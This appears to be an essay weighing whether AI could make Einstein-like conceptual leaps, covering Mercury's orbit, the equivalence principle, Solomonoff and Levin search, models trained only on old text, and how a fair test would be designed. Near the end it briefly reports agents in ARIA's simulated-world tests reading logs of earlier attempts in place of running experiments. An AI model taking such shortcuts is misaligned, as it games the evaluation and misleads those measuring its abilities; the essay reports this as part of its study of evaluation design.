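Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in 2024 that human theorising is forward-looking, while AI is backward-looking. One of their examples is the Wright brothers. Many experts around 1900 thought that powered flight was impossible or far off, and a language model trained on their writings would probably have given the same answer. The Wrights disagreed, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each.

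Felin and Holweg are right that prevailing opinion is a poor guide to discoveries, but a model doesn't have to follow the opinions in its data. For example, Astra disproved conjectures that Erdős had believed. Part of the Wrights' advantage over the published literature was new data from testing about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel they had built. An AI system connected to a laboratory could also collect new data.

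### The evidence Einstein had

Zahavy's first premise is true if "error" means the size of the mistake. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy is less than one ten-millionth of the angle the planet covers in that time.

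But the statistical significance of an error depends on its size relative to the uncertainty of the measurement. Astronomers knew the discrepancy to within a few arcseconds, so it couldn't be a measurement error. If errors are normally distributed, an observation is about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable under a prediction that is off by ten standard errors than under a correct one. A learner trained to assign probabilities, as language models are, would have a large loss on such an observation.

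Einstein used this evidence. In December 1907 he wrote to a friend that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit. His draft theory of 1913 failed to do so. Zahavy lists this failure among the reasons Einstein had lost confidence in the theory by 1915.

Zahavy also counts the equality of gravitational and inertial mass as a success for Newton, but it is better evidence for Einstein. In Newton's theory, an object's gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it, and its inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate. The theory doesn't require the ratio between them to be the same for every material, but Loránd Eötvös found that it was, to about one part in a billion. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that the ratios for two materials were equally likely to differ by any amount up to 100 per cent in either direction. They would have given such close agreement a chance of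 one in a billion, while the equivalence principle makes it certain. The figure depends on the assumed range, and a Newtonian could add the equality as another law, but *The Coherence Principle* (2026) points out that it would then be an unexplained coincidence.

The best reason to look for a new theory of gravity was a contradiction between Newton's theory and special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Under Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly, so if the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once. Under special relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so the Earth would stay in its orbit for about eight minutes. Zahavy concedes that a conceptual clash rather than a failed prediction started Einstein's search. He also thinks an AI system that looks for inconsistencies in the literature could plausibly find the one between Newton's absolute time and a constant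 speed of light. So Einstein did have an error to learn from, though checking each theory's predictions separately would not have revealed it.

*The Coherence Principle* scores theories by how well they fit the principles of physics that experiments have already confirmed. General relativity scores badly against the physics of 1900, but against the physics of 1915, which included special relativity, it scores better than Newton's theory. The paper calculates these scores with hindsight and doesn't claim that Einstein reasoned this way, but it suggests that the jump to general relativity was much shorter after special relativity was published in 1905.

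### Whether axioms can be deduced

No theory can prove its own axioms without assuming them, but an axiom of one theory may follow from another theory. Special relativity has two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and so is the speed of light. James Clerk Maxwell's 1860s equations for electricity and magnetism determine the speed of light. If they are laws of physics, the first postulate makes them hold for all these observers, and the second postulate follows. Henri Poincaré had already stated the first postulate as a general principle in 1904.

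The formula for time in the new theory was also in print. If one observer moves at velocity v relative to another, their times t′ and t are related by

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where x is the position of an event and c is the speed of light. Zahavy notes that earlier physicists treated t′ as "fictitious time", while Einstein treated it as time itself. The 1905 paper didn't cite the two works in which the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had developed much of this mathematics, and *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) asks how much of that earlier work it silently absorbed. Part of Einstein's achievement was to take literally a symbol that other people had already written down.

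The equivalence principle is harder to deduce, but much of the reasoning is algebra. In a closed box on the Earth's surface, gravity pulls an object down with a force m_g·g, where m_g is its gravitational mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a box accelerating upwards at g in empty space, an object behaves as if a force m_i·g pulled it down, where m_i is its inertial mass. If the two masses are equal, so are the forces, and no experiment with falling objects can distinguish the boxes. Deriving this requires Newton's equations but no experience of falling. Einstein then assumed that no experiment of any kind, including one with light, could distinguish them. He had to guess this, because it didn't follow from anything known.

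### Abduction as a search

A machine can also make guesses, and one that lists every string will eventually print any theory someone can write down. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to choose among such theories. His method gives every program that reproduces the data a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This favors simple explanations without excluding complicated ones, but because of the halting problem, no computer can carry out the method exactly.

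In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search method that a computer can run. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of n bits about 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. If one of these programs produces a solution and checks it in t steps, the search finishes within about 2ⁿ × t steps. For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, that is about a billion steps. For a 100-bit program that takes the same number of steps, it is about 10³³, or 40 billion years at 10¹⁵ steps per second.

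These searches can produce new concepts if a concept is a definition that a program reuses. Suppose a definition takes 50 bits and shortens each of 20 laws by 10 bits. The whole theory becomes 150 bits shorter, so a preference for short programs favours introducing the concept.

Training speeds up the search by making some hypotheses more probable. If a model gives the right 100-bit hypothesis a probability of one in a million, it will produce it about once in a million attempts, far sooner than a blind search would. Whether a model can make Einstein's jump would then depend on the probability it gives the idea, and on whether anyone can write a scorer that can identify good theories.

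Zahavy objects that a system looking for the simplest description would have kept Newton's theory and added an undiscovered planet, called Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. The path to general relativity made the theory more complicated before it became simpler. This is a good objection to any method that accepts a change only if it helps immediately, but not to Solomonoff's or Levin's method, because neither requires a series of small improvements. Astronomers also preferred Vulcan for decades, and reasonably, because the same kind of reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846. Many physicists likewise kept the ether theory after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light supposedly travelled. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* says that many, including Michelson, concluded that the ether's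 effects must be hidden.

A search can test only hypotheses that its language can already express, so in a sense it never gains a new concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this argument about people and concluded that most human concepts are innate. If he was right, people can't form new concepts by testing hypotheses either. But if a definition built from old terms counts as a new concept, then machines can form new concepts too.

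Neither search method chooses its own question. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) consider choosing questions and inventing the principles that guide a new theory to be the critical missing skills. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They give examples of AI making the first two kinds of discovery, but put only a question mark for frameworks. They attribute the recent emphasis on prediction to human incentives and practical choices, which could change.

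One candidate for a new theory is an approach to quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published in November 2026. He developed it with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. Reactions were mixed, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the approach works, someone would have to establish which of its ideas came from the model.

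### World models and new architectures

Zahavy's remedy is a *world model*, a network that simulates an environment in which an agent can act. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, the agent might cut the cable of a simulated lift and observe what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes letting a language model call such a simulator while reasoning, much as models already call calculators.

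A world model would still be a program with initial parameters and training data, running on a physical computer, and so would a system with any new architecture that could make the maps Misra has in mind. By Zahavy's and Misra's own accounts, then, the limit depends on the architecture, and Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" describes language models, not machines in general.

A world model may not supply what is missing. A simulator trained on ordinary video could show that objects fall together in an accelerating lift, but that already follows from the algebra. It wouldn't show gravity bending light, because the effect is far too small to see in such video. Einstein hadn't seen the effect either. He predicted it by extending his equivalence principle to light. Zahavy also quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but a language model works with lists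 of numbers, not words, between its input and its output.

### Models trained only on old text

Asking a current model to discover relativity doesn't test whether it can form a new concept, because, as Panchekha points out, the theory is already in its training data. Instructing the model to act as if it had never seen the theory doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, but a model might still recognise them. A cleaner method is to train a model only on text from before the discovery.

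Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in early 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes it as giving a system everything known before 1911 and requiring it to produce general relativity. Rosa Del Mar (2026) reports that Misra proposed a similar test for a model given only pre-1916 physics.

Training a model on text from before 1911 or before 1916 would not test Zahavy's claim. Einstein wrote about the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article, so text from before 1911 already contains the jump, and Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do the rest. Text from before 1916 also contains the finished equations, which Einstein presented in November 1915. Testing the jump would require using only text from before the 1907 article, and testing special relativity would require using only text from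 before September 1905.

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test whether the model could derive either theory of relativity, but the model could still be tested on later discoveries. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose cutoff falls after the equivalence principle but before the final version of general relativity. No model is known to have derived relativity from text that predates it.

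A failure by a model of this size wouldn't mean much. *Time Machine Experiments* gives talkie's training set as 260 billion tokens. Its training took about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A very large training run in the mid-2020s took roughly 25,000 times as many. Modern models trained with about as much compute as talkie can't do research in theoretical physics, even though their data include relativity.

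A success would be suspect unless the researchers could rule out leaks of later text into the training data, such as a modern preface in a scanned book. Talkie's developers didn't use modern AI models to transcribe old pages, because these can insert present-day facts. To check for leaks, TypewriterLM's developers measured the probability their model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Descriptions of events after the training cutoff should be less probable, and on the whole they were.

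A model's surprise at events doesn't always rise sharply at its cutoff date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff began to show more surprise before that date. Much of its data on the period came from court chronicles that end in 1820, and scholars didn't compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. Some models without that cutoff also showed a rise, so a rise doesn't prove that the cutoff worked. Tests like these also average over many events, so they could miss a single leaked page about relativity, which could spoil the experiment.

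### Invented laws and unpublished problems

Researchers can avoid leaks by testing models on invented laws of physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* describes such a test, which evaluates four steps separately: finding a regularity, stating it so that others can use it, making predictions from it and reviewing the result. *LLMs Can See the Smoke* (2026) tested whether models could identify hidden changes, called mutations, and found that models often identified only some of the mutations when several interacted.

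Such partial success suggests that models can find some rules that nobody told them, though not reliably. How new these rules are depends on the design of the worlds. If a world only changes an exponent in a familiar formula, the model needs no new concept.

Tests set in invented worlds can also leak answers. The British research funding agency ARIA (2026) tested agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. When logs of earlier attempts were visible, agents sometimes tried to read them instead of running new experiments to work out the rules.

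Another approach is to test models on real research problems whose answers aren't yet public, such as the 50 in theoretical physics. Models were about as accurate on these without internet access, but *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* cautions that the training data may still have helped. The article adds that models are still better at solving problems with checkable answers than at choosing an important problem, asking the right question and knowing when to change direction. Shalyt and colleagues would agree, but GPT-6-Astra's score doesn't measure those skills, because physicists had already chosen and stated the problems.

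### What a fair test would need

A fair test of whether a model could make Einstein's jump would train it on text that ends before anyone published the idea, and would check that text for leaks of the idea itself as well as mentions of later events. The prompt would describe the problem as physicists saw it at the time, without pointing to the facts that later proved important. The model could request the result of any experiment that was possible then, since physicists could run experiments too. A second model of the same size, trained on text that includes the theory, would show whether models of that size can use it at all.

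The organisers would also have to allow many attempts and report all of them. The world had roughly a thousand academic physicists in the early 1900s, and one person, Albert Einstein, then a patent clerk, came up with the equivalence principle. If a model had one chance in a thousand of finding it on each attempt, it would need about 3,000 independent attempts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once.
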